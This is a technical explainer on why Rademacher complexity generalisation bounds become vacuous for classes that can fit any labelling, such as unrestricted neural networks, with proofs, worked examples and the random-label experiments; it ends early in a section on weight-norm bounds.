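# Why Rademacher complexity bounds become vacuous for unrestricted hypothesis classes, and the workarounds used for neural networks

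## What a Rademacher complexity bound says

Rademacher complexity is a measure, from statistical learning theory, of how rich a set of functions is. It measures how closely the best function in the set can match labels assigned to the data points by coin flips. If no function in the set matches random labels well, any of them that performs well on its training data will perform about as well on new data from the same source. A large neural network with no limit on its weights can match random labels perfectly, so the standard bound gives an upper limit of 1 or more on the error rate, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Theorists have proposed several workarounds, most of which shrink the set of functions or measure something narrower than the worst case over the whole set.

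In supervised classification, a learner receives $n$ labelled examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, such as images $x_i$ with a label $y_i$ of $+1$ for "cat" and $-1$ for "not a cat". The theory assumes that these examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and that future examples will come from the same distribution. A training algorithm picks a function $f$ from a hypothesis class $\mathcal F$, the set of functions it can choose from. For a neural network, each setting of the weights gives a function in $\mathcal F$. The training error $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)$ is the fraction of the sample $S$ that $f$ misclassifies, and the true error $\mathrm{err}(f)$ is the probability that $f$ misclassifies a new example. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. Only the training error is observable, but adding an upper bound on the gap to it gives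 an upper bound on the true error.

For a function that someone fixes before seeing the data, this is easy. Each example is an independent trial, the training error is an average of $n$ trials, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such averages, gives

$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)-\mathrm{err}(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 examples, the two errors lie within about 5 percentage points of each other with probability 99%.

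This argument does not apply to a trained $f$, because the algorithm chooses $f$ after looking at the sample. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each label every input by a coin flip, and the sample has ten examples. Every classifier has a true error of about one half, but the chance that at least one gets all ten examples right is about 62%. If one does, an algorithm that picks the best performer will have a training error of zero. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each classifier individually, but not for the one selected by its performance on the sample.

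If the class is finite, the union bound fixes this by adding up the failure probabilities of its members. The limit on the gap gains a $\ln|\mathcal F|$ term and becomes $\sqrt{(\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(2/\delta))/(2n)}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the statement fails. *Generalization* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives the example of picking the best of 100 randomly initialised, untrained networks. For 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the margin of error grows only from 5.1 to 7.0 percentage points.

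A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, where $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is useless. Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, give the example of all functions from the unit interval to itself. This class contains a function that equals 1 on the sample points and 0 everywhere else, so its average on the sample is 1 and its true average is 0, however large the sample. Some infinite classes do admit a bound, because the size of a class matters less than how freely its members can vary on the sample. The same notes later bound the class of all intervals on the line, with a complexity that shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log n)/n}$, so their conclusion that no infinite class admits a bound is too strong.

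What the learner needs is uniform convergence: with high probability over the draw of the sample, the training error and the true error are close for every function in the class at once. Then it no longer matters how the algorithm chose. Uniform convergence also ensures that minimising the training error is a sensible thing to do. If $\hat f$ has the lowest training error in the class and $f^*$ the lowest true error, then

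$$\mathrm{err}(\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f^*)\le 2\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathrm{err}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)\big|,$$

since each function's true error is within one supremum of its training error, and $\hat f$ wins on training error. (The supremum, sup, is the least upper bound, in effect the maximum.)

### Fitting coin flips

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate the definition by estimating a function's gap from a random split of the sample into a training half and a test half. In the difference between the errors on the two halves, each example the function gets wrong has a plus sign if it is in one half and a minus sign if it is in the other. A random split therefore amounts to a string of random signs, except that coin flips rarely produce two exactly equal halves. Rademacher complexity measures, up to scale, the largest such difference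 over the class.

Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$ on the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\sigma_1f(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_nf(x_n)\big)\Big].$$

For each draw of the signs, we choose the function that agrees with them best, and only then average the agreement over all draws. Averaging again over samples of size $n$ gives the expected Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$.

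Rademacher complexity can be computed by hand for three points on a line, $x_1<x_2<x_3$, which have eight equally likely strings of signs. The first example is a class of two classifiers, "always $+1$" and "always $-1$". On the strings $+++$ and $---$, one of them agrees with all three signs, for a sum of 3. On the other six strings, the better classifier agrees with two signs and disagrees with one, for a sum of 1. The average is $(2\cdot3+6\cdot1)/8=1.5$, and dividing by $n=3$ gives a complexity of 0.5.

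One-sided thresholds answer $-1$ to the left of some cut-off and $+1$ from there on, so on three points they can produce the labellings $+++$, $-++$, $--+$ and $---$. Those four strings score 3 and the other four score 1, so the average is 2 and the complexity is $2/3$. The class of all labellings matches every string and always scores 3, so its complexity is 1. A single fixed classifier matches coin flips half the time on average, so its complexity is 0. Thresholds that may point either way fall between the one-sided thresholds and the class of all labellings. *Rademacher Complexity & Growth Function* (Kandasamy, Zhang and Pickens, 2023) counts six possible labellings for them on three points, compared with four for one-sided thresholds.

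| Class | Labellings of the three points | Empirical Rademacher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed classifier | 1 | 0 |
| Two constant classifiers | 2 | 1/2 |
| One-sided thresholds | 4 | 2/3 |
| Two-sided thresholds | 6 | 5/6 |
| All labellings | 8 | 1 |

The small classes have relatively high complexity on three points because one of the two constants always matches at least two of three coin flips. With 1,000 points, the complexity of the two constants drops to about 0.025, while that of all labellings is 1 for every $n$.

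For classifiers with values $\pm1$ there is a more practical reading. The agreement between $f$ and the signs equals one minus twice the error $f$ makes when the signs serve as labels, so

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)=1-2\,\mathbb E_\sigma\big[\text{lowest training error in }\mathcal F\text{ on the labels }\sigma\big].$$

One can thus estimate the complexity by training on randomly relabelled data, as Koltchinskii observed in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* (2001). He commented that a reasonable class should separate the positive from the negative examples when the labels are right and fail to do so when they are random. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, added that for large $n$ a single sample and a single draw of the signs suffice for a good estimate. However, finding the best fit to random labels is a hard optimisation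 problem for most classes of interest.

Mathematicians used random signs in proofs long before anyone computed with them. Koltchinskii traces their use in the theory of empirical averages to his own work of 1981, to Pollard in 1982 and especially to Giné and Zinn in 1984. He proposed using Rademacher complexity itself as a penalty on complex classes, in place of penalties based on the VC dimension (the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way). VC penalties have to cover the worst possible distribution, so they are often far too large for the distribution at hand. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning* describes an early experiment by Lozano in which the new penalty did better than both VC penalties and cross-validation on a toy problem of choosing among unions of intervals.

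Two papers from 2002 then gave the subject its current form. *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers* (Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002), published in February, used the name "Rademacher complexity function". Koltchinskii and Panchenko were motivated partly by neural networks, whose VC dimension, they noted, can be very large or even infinite, which rules out a direct use of VC bounds. In November, Bartlett and Mendelson published the version that most textbooks now teach, and showed that it is never much worse than the VC bounds and can be considerably better.

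### The theorem

Let $\ell(f,z)$ be the loss of $f$ on an example $z=(x,y)$, with values between 0 and 1, and let $\ell\circ\mathcal F$ be the class of functions $z\mapsto\ell(f,z)$, one for each $f$. Read $\mathrm{err}$ and $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S$ as the average loss on the distribution and on the sample, which the literature calls the true risk and the empirical risk. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

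$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term, which lets the bound hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, is small. It is 0.007 for 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$. A variant of the bound replaces the expected complexity with the empirical complexity, which depends only on the observed sample. Bandeira and colleagues give the last term of this variant as $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.

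Textbooks differ over the factor 2, and the reason is harmless. For classifiers with values $\pm1$, the 0-1 loss (1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise) equals $(1-yf(x))/2$. The constant half contributes nothing on average once random signs multiply it. The product $-\sigma_i y_i$ is just another fair coin. What remains is $\mathfrak R_n(\ell\circ\mathcal F)=\tfrac12\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$, so the 2 cancels:

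$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The two-point example of Kandasamy and colleagues confirms the halving. Two-sided thresholds can label two points in all four ways, so their complexity is 1 when computed on the classifiers and $1/2$ when computed on their losses. The original paper needs a second conversion because Bartlett and Mendelson use $2/n$ where the modern definition has $1/n$, so their bound contains half their complexity. They also take the absolute value of the sum, which can only make the complexity larger.

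### The proof

The proof concerns one random quantity, the largest gap in the class:

$$\Phi(S)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathrm{err}(f)-\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)\big).$$

No function in the class, and so no function that training could return, has a gap above $\Phi(S)$.

The proof first replaces $\Phi(S)$ with its average over samples. Changing one example in the sample changes the average loss of any function by at most $1/n$, so the largest gap, $\Phi(S)$, also changes by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from plain averages to any quantity that changes little when one example changes. Here it gives $\Phi(S)\le\mathbb E[\Phi(S)]+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, which accounts for the last term of the theorem.

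The average still contains the unknown true error. To remove it, imagine a second sample $S'=(z_1',\dots,z_n')$ from the same distribution, the "ghost" sample, which nobody ever collects. The true error of $f$ is its expected error on $S'$. Moving that expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result:

$$\mathbb E[\Phi(S)]\le\mathbb E_{S,S'}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell(f,z_i')-\ell(f,z_i)\big)\Big].$$

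Sutherland (2025) explains in *Rademacher Complexity* that the inequality has this direction because a function chosen to maximise the gap on a particular ghost sample can overfit to that sample, while one chosen to maximise the average gap cannot. The right-hand side is the largest amount by which any function in the class does worse on a test set than on a training set of equal size.

The next step introduces the random signs $\sigma_i$. The examples $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them produces an equally likely pair of samples. The swap flips the sign of the $i$-th difference for every $f$ at once. We can therefore flip a coin for each $i$ to decide whether to swap, which multiplies the $i$-th difference by $\sigma_i$ without changing the expectation.

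Finally, split the sum into its ghost part and its real part. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, and $-\sigma_i$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_i$, so each part contributes one copy of the complexity:

$$\mathbb E[\Phi(S)]\le 2\,\mathbb E_{S,\sigma}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(f,z_i)\Big]=2\,\mathfrak R_n(\ell\circ\mathcal F).$$

Sonoda (2025) checked the argument by computer, using the proof language Lean 4, in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*.

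The class $\mathcal F$ enters this proof only through the supremum. McDiarmid's inequality uses the range of the loss and the independence of the examples, and exchanging $z_i$ and $z_i'$ requires only that they come from the same distribution. The training algorithm plays no part in the proof, because the first step replaces the function that training returned with the worst function it could have returned.

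A better proof could not tighten this step much for the class as a whole, because Koltchinskii also records an inequality in the other direction. With absolute values around both the gap and the sum over signs, the expected largest gap is at least half the complexity of the loss class minus $1/(2\sqrt n)$. When the complexity is large, the class therefore contains functions whose training error is far from their expected error, though training may never find them.

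A bound is vacuous when it is no better than what we know without any data. An error rate can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. The class of all labellings has a complexity of 1, so its bound is at least 1 even with zero training error and before the confidence term is added. Sutherland shows that minimising training error over all possible classifiers is then guaranteed only an expected error of at most 1. A bound slightly below 1 is not vacuous by this definition, but it is still of little use. For example, uniform guessing among ten equally common classes already achieves an error of 0.9.

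## Why a class that can fit any labels makes the bound vacuous

A class of classifiers shatters a sample if it can produce all $2^n$ possible labellings of the inputs. The class of all labellings in the three-point example shatters its three points, and any class that shatters its sample has a complexity of exactly 1 for the same reason. Whatever signs the coins produce, the class contains an $f$ with $f(x_i)=\sigma_i$ for every $i$. Each term $\sigma_if(x_i)$ then equals $\sigma_i^2=1$, and

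$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma[\,\underbrace{1+\dots+1}_{n}\,]=1.$$

Conversely, a class of $\pm1$ classifiers that misses even one labelling has complexity below 1, because the sum reaches $n$ only when every sign matches.

A Rademacher complexity of 1 makes the bound vacuous, and more data does not help as long as the class can fit any labels on the larger sample.

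The bound has to be this weak for such a class. Suppose the inputs come from a pool of $N$ equally likely images, each with a fixed label, and the class shatters the whole pool. Then for any sample of $n$ images, the class contains a function that labels the sampled images correctly and every other image in the pool incorrectly. Its training error is 0 and its true error is at least $1-n/N$, which is 99% if the pool is a hundred times as large as the sample. Because the theorem covers every function in the class, no valid version of it could bound the gap by less than 0.99 in that case.

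### Running the proof backwards

The pool argument works only if the class shatters many more points than the learner has examples. But a large complexity on samples of size $n$ already guarantees that some function has a large gap. The proof, called desymmetrisation, reverses the steps of the earlier proof.

Let $\mathcal G$ be the loss class, with values between 0 and 1. Write $\mathbb Eg$ for the average of $g$ over the distribution and $\widehat{\mathbb E}g$ for its average on the sample, and put absolute values in both the complexity and the gap:

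$$R=\mathbb E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big|,\qquad D=\mathbb E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\big|\mathbb Eg-\widehat{\mathbb E}g\big|.$$

First subtract the mean $\mathbb Eg$ from each $g(z_i)$ in $R$. The part removed is $\mathbb Eg$ times an average of $n$ random signs. Since $\mathbb Eg$ is at most 1 and the average of the signs has an expected size of at most $1/\sqrt n$, this costs at most $1/\sqrt n$. Then replace $\mathbb Eg$ with an average over a ghost sample $z_1',\dots,z_n'$, which can only increase the supremum:

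$$R\le\mathbb E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(g(z_i)-g(z_i')\big)\Big|+\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

The swapping argument from the earlier proof now lets us drop the signs. What remains is the largest difference between a function's averages on two independent samples. Going from one sample average to the true average and from there to the other sample average costs at most $D$ each time, so the difference is at most $2D$. Rearranging gives

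$$D\ge\frac R2-\frac1{2\sqrt n}.$$

This is the inequality from Koltchinskii mentioned in the previous section. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) state it in *Deep learning* with a slightly larger subtracted term, $\sqrt{(\ln2)/(2n)}$, next to the familiar upper bound $D\le2R$. Together the two inequalities show that uniform convergence holds exactly when the complexity goes to zero. The paper also shows that the largest gap on one sample is usually close to its average $D$. For 50,000 examples, the two differ by less than 0.01 with probability above 99.9%.

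If a class shatters its samples, its 0-1 losses have a complexity of at least $1/2$, so $D$ is at least 0.248 for 50,000 examples. The upper bound on $D$ is 1, so a better proof could lower that bound by at most a factor of about four. No proof could make the bound shrink as the sample grows while the class continues to shatter the sample.

Bartlett and Mendelson proved a tighter relation for the largest difference between a function's average on the first half of the data and its average on the second half, which depends only on the sample. If the class contains $-f$ along with every $f$, this difference is within $4\sqrt{2/n}$ (0.025 for 50,000 examples) of twice the complexity. If the class shatters the sample, some function equals $+1$ on the entire first half and $-1$ on the entire second half, which makes the difference as large as possible.

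The looseness thus comes from the demand for a guarantee that covers all functions at once.

### Outputs without a scale

So far the functions have been classifiers with values $\pm1$. A network computes a real number and takes its sign, and the complexity of these real-valued outputs is infinite when the network is unrestricted.

Multiplying every function in a class by a constant $c>0$ multiplies its complexity by $c$. For a network with no limit on its weights, however, this multiplication leaves the class unchanged, because the last layer's weights can absorb the factor. The complexity must then satisfy

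$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)=c\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)\quad\text{for every }c>0,$$

and only 0 and infinity do. It is 0 only if every function in the class equals zero on every sample input. If some $f$ doesn't, choose the signs that match its outputs. The sum is then positive, and scaling $f$ up makes it as large as we like.

The bound can also be vacuous for a class that cannot fit every labelling of the sample. The linear functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ on the plane can produce only about $2n$ of the $2^n$ labellings of $n$ points, and their complexity as classifiers goes to zero as $n$ grows. But they have infinite complexity as real-valued functions when $w$ is unlimited.

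The distinction matters because many bounds start from the real-valued outputs. They use the contraction principle, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard way to pass from a class of functions to the losses of those functions. If the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in the output, the complexity of the losses is at most $\rho$ times that of the outputs. This inequality is useless when the complexity of the outputs is infinite, so any bound of this kind must first limit the scale of the outputs, usually by limiting the norms of the weights.

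### A two-layer network that fits any labels

How large must a network be before it can fit any labels? Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a very simple network with $2n+d$ weights can do it for any $n$ distinct inputs in $d$ dimensions. The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It computes

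$$f(z)=\sum_{j=1}^nw_j\max\{\langle a,z\rangle-b_j,\,0\}.$$

The vector $a$ has $d$ entries, and there are $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$, which makes $2n+d$ in total.

The proof first maps each input $z_i$ to a number $x_i=\langle a,z_i\rangle$, where the vector $a$ must give different inputs different numbers. Two different inputs get the same number only if $a$ is perpendicular to their difference. Since there are finitely many pairs, a randomly chosen direction for $a$ works with probability 1. We then number the inputs so that $x_1<x_2<\dots<x_n$.

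Now put one threshold just before each point, so that $b_1<x_1<b_2<x_2<\dots<b_n<x_n$. Hidden unit $j$ outputs zero on every point before its threshold and a positive number on every point after it. Fitting the targets $y_1,\dots,y_n$ means solving the linear system

$$Aw=y,\qquad A_{ij}=\max\{x_i-b_j,\,0\}.$$

The matrix $A$ has zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it, so it is invertible, and a solution exists for every $y$. We can find the solution one weight at a time. The first weight sets the output on $x_1$. The second corrects the output on $x_2$ without changing the output on $x_1$, because the second unit outputs zero there. Each later weight likewise corrects the output on its own point without changing the outputs on earlier points.

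For example, three points could lie at 1, 2 and 3, with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. For the labels $+1,-1,+1$, the first unit must output 1 from an input of 0.5, so $w_1=2$. This unit contributes 3 at the second point, and the second unit must bring the total down to $-1$, so $w_2=-8$. The third weight is 16. For the labels $+1,+1,+1$, the weights are only 2, $-4$ and 4. Labels that alternate between neighbours need larger weights, and halving all the distances along the line doubles the weights, but an unrestricted class has no penalty for large weights.

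Earlier constructions needed on the order of $dn$ weights. Zhang and colleagues also show how to exchange width for depth, using $k$ layers of width about $n/k$. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Zhang and colleagues cropped each image to 2,352 numbers. If no image occurs twice, about 122,000 weights are enough for a two-layer network that is right on every training image and wrong on every test image. The networks they trained on this collection were larger, with between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights.

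### Counting labellings

Some classes fall short of shattering the sample and are still too rich for a useful bound. The growth function $\Pi(n)$ is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any $n$ points. Massart's lemma turns this count into a limit on the complexity:

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\Pi(n)}n}.$$

To prove it, take any $\lambda>0$. For a single labelling, $\sigma_1f(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_nf(x_n)$ is a sum of $n$ random signs, and the expectation of $e^{\lambda\cdot\text{sum}}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2n/2}$. Since $e^{\lambda\cdot\text{largest sum}}$ is at most the total of $e^{\lambda\cdot\text{sum}}$ over all $\Pi(n)$ labellings, its expectation is at most $\Pi(n)e^{\lambda^2n/2}$. By Jensen's inequality, the expected largest sum is then at most $\ln\Pi(n)/\lambda+\lambda n/2$. The best choice of $\lambda$ makes this $\sqrt{2n\ln\Pi(n)}$,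 and dividing by $n$ gives the lemma.

For a class that produces all $2^n$ labellings, the lemma gives $\sqrt{2\ln2}\approx1.18$, slightly worse than the true value of 1. It becomes useful when the growth function is much smaller than $2^n$, which happens once the sample is larger than the VC dimension. From here on, $d$ stands for the VC dimension (the size of the largest shattered set). The Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, use for the same purpose, gives $\Pi(n)\le(en/d)^d$ for $n\ge d$. Up to $n=d$ the growth function doubles with each additional point, and beyond that it grows only like a power of $n$. Substituting this into Massart's lemma gives

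$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)\le\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}n}.$$

For a sample of 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the right-hand side takes these values:

| VC dimension | Limit on the complexity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 1.02 |
| 50,000 | 1.41 |

The bound exceeds 1 once the VC dimension $d$ reaches about 19% of the sample size $n$. When $d$ exceeds $n$, the Sauer–Shelah lemma no longer applies, and the class can shatter some samples of size $n$.

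Theorists know the VC dimension of ReLU networks almost exactly. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of a network with $p$ parameters and $L$ layers lies between $c\,pL\log(p/L)$ and $C\,pL\log p$, for some constants $c$ and $C$. The VC dimension can therefore be far larger than the number of parameters. One case of the lower bound is a network with 1,322 parameters and 53 layers that shatters 10,000 points. The points are pairs $(j,i)$, with $j$ from 1 to 1,000 and $i$ from 1 to 10. Each of 1,000 weights stores ten labels as its binary digits. The first layer selects weight $j$, and the later layers extract its digits one at a time until they reach digit $i$.

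Theorists proved this lower bound using an architecture and a set of points chosen for the purpose. A VC dimension above $n$ does not imply that a given network can shatter the photographs in a given training set. The construction of Zhang and colleagues partly addresses this limitation because it works on every set of distinct inputs, though only for their own architecture.

Rounding the weights still leaves the bound vacuous for large networks. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that a network with $p$ weights stored in 64 bits each belongs to a finite class with at most $2^{64p}$ members, so the union bound applies. But with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 examples, the resulting bound on the gap is about 27. With that many examples, it drops below 1 only for networks with fewer than about 2,250 weights.

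The VC dimension also depends on details of the functions that hardly matter for prediction. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give an example with a single adjustable weight and a ReLU with a ripple added, $\max\{x+\alpha\sin x,\,0\}$. The class has infinite VC dimension however small the ripple is, but its VC dimension is a small constant without the ripple. Taking the sign can turn tiny differences in the output into different labels. This is one reason later bounds use the size of the output as well as its sign.

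The VC analysis is, however, accurate for the worst possible data distribution. For any method of picking a function from the class, there is a distribution on which the chosen function's true error exceeds the lowest in the class by at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. Good results on photographs must therefore come from properties of the photographs, the labels or the training method that the VC dimension does not measure.

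### Training on random labels

Training does not necessarily find the weights that fit random labels. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a tempting hope that this procedure might be unable to fit random labels on natural data.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard networks can fit any labels by training them twice, once on the real labels and once on random labels, with the same images and training settings.

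The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small version of Inception, an image network from Google, along with a small AlexNet (an earlier image network) and plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. All the results given here are for training without regularisation. Every network reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, and the other results were as follows.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
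|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The Inception network fitted both the true and the random labels perfectly. Its test accuracy was about 86% after training on the true labels and about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, after training on the random ones. The network with one hidden layer fitted more than 99% of the random labels with only 512 hidden units. The theorem does not cover this network, because the $2n+d$ construction would need 50,000 hidden units.

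Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels by only a small constant factor, and the learning rate did not need retuning. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and did so faster than they fitted real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images lie further apart from one another than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to assign them arbitrary labels. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels increased.

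ImageNet is a much larger test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Without regularisation, the full-size Inception V3 network reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy on random labels, compared with 99.53% and 59.80% on the true labels.

These experiments have ten or a thousand classes, but the complexity in the theorem is defined for two, so we can split the classes into two equal groups and label one $+1$ and the other $-1$. Uniformly random class labels then become fair coin flips, and a network that predicts the right class also predicts the right group. By the formula from the previous section, a training error of $e$ on these binary labels implies a complexity of at least about $1-2e$. The complexity is therefore about 1 for the small Inception network on CIFAR-10 and at least about 0.90 for Inception V3 on ImageNet.

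A single draw of random labels is enough to estimate the complexity for samples this large. Gradient descent may miss the best fit, but a better fit would only raise the estimate. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* correctly states that computing the complexity exactly is infeasible for modern networks, but a training run that fits the random labels is enough to show that the complexity is near its maximum of 1.

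### Weight decay and dropout

Practitioners usually train with some regularisation, so the class that matters may be smaller than the full one. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, which Zhang and colleagues note is equivalent to confining the weights to a ball. Dropout randomly switches off units during training.

With weight decay at its default strength, Inception and the network with three hidden layers still fitted 100% of the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the network with one hidden layer fitted 99.21%. AlexNet failed to converge, which is the only result that suggests a smaller class, but a failed training run doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist. On ImageNet, weight decay lowered the training accuracy on random labels from 95.20% to 87.81%, or to 91.18% with dropout added. Even an accuracy of 87.81% implies a complexity of at least 0.76 after the conversion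 to two groups, which is higher than the error of 0.5 achieved by guessing.

The networks also kept most of their test accuracy without regularisation. On CIFAR-10, weight decay alone changed Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 77.84% with data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), dropout and weight decay, and 59.80% without them. Even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% that guessing would achieve.

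### The labels drop out of the complexity

The two CIFAR-10 runs use the same images, architecture and sample size. They differ only in the labels, which do not appear in the definition of $\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(\mathcal F)$. The complexity still does not depend on the labels under the 0-1 loss, because the random signs absorb them. It is therefore identical in the two runs, while the generalisation gap is about 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other.

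The problem extends to any bound that adds to the training error a number depending only on the class, the inputs and the sample size, whatever its constants and whether or not it uses Rademacher complexity. If the bound holds for all labellings, it holds for random ones, where the training error is 0 and the true error is 90%, so the number must be at least 0.9. The same number applies to the true labels, so the bound there is also at least 0.9, although the network's actual error is about 14%. Refining the proof or the complexity measure cannot help unless the number also depends on the labels or the trained weights.

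*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) makes this a general requirement. A good bound should be higher for a data set with corrupted labels than for the original, and it should correctly follow changes in the amount of data and in the architecture. The complexity of the full class fails the first test by construction. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to uniform stability, which measures how much the trained function can change when one example changes. Its definition takes the worst case over all data sets, so it does not depend on the actual labels either.

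### What the experiment leaves open

The random-label experiment rules out explanations based on the architecture alone, but not bounds that depend on the trained weights, because training on true labels and training on random labels produce different weights. In the three-point example, fitting the alternating labels required output weights of up to 16, while fitting the constant labels required only up to 4. If something similar happens in real networks, a bound that grows with the size of the weights could be small for a network trained on true labels and large for one trained on random labels.

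The theorem can still be applied to an unrestricted class by dividing it into nested classes $\mathcal F_1\subset\mathcal F_2\subset\dots$, for example by the size of the weights, and bounding the complexity of each. After training, one uses the bound for the smallest class that contains the trained function. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin show that balancing training error against a penalty for complexity does nearly as well as knowing the best class in advance. Each class still needs its own uniform guarantee, and a later proof shows that uniform convergence can fail even on the functions training finds.

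Zhang and colleagues found reason to doubt that the size of the weights is the right thing to measure. They fitted MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a linear method that picks the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. On the raw images, the weights had a norm of about 220 and the test error was 1.2%. After a preprocessing step that extracts simple visual features, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. This is imperfect evidence against using norms, because preprocessing also changes the scale of the inputs, and a proper bound takes both into account. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) pursues a weight-dependent bound that also accounts for the random weights from which training starts.

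## Limiting the norms of the weights

With no limit on the weights, a network can scale its outputs up at will, which is why their complexity is infinite. A limit on the weights stops this. The simplest case is the class of linear functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le B$, on inputs with $\|x_i\|\le X$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary Euclidean length. Its complexity satisfies

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\sup_{\|w\|\le B}\Big\langle w,\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\rangle=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}\le\frac{BX}{\sqrt n}.$$

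The second equality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The inner product is at most $B$ times the length of the signed sum, and a $w$ of length $B$ in the direction of that sum attains this value. The next step uses Jensen's inequality to bound the average length by the square root of the average squared length. Expanding the squared length gives the terms $\|x_i\|^2$ and the cross terms $\sigma_i\sigma_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$, which average to zero because the signs are independent.

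The bound does not depend on the number of input coordinates. For 50,000 inputs of length at most 1 and $B=10$, the complexity is at most 0.045. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the output, the theorem limits the generalisation gap to 0.096 with probability 99%.

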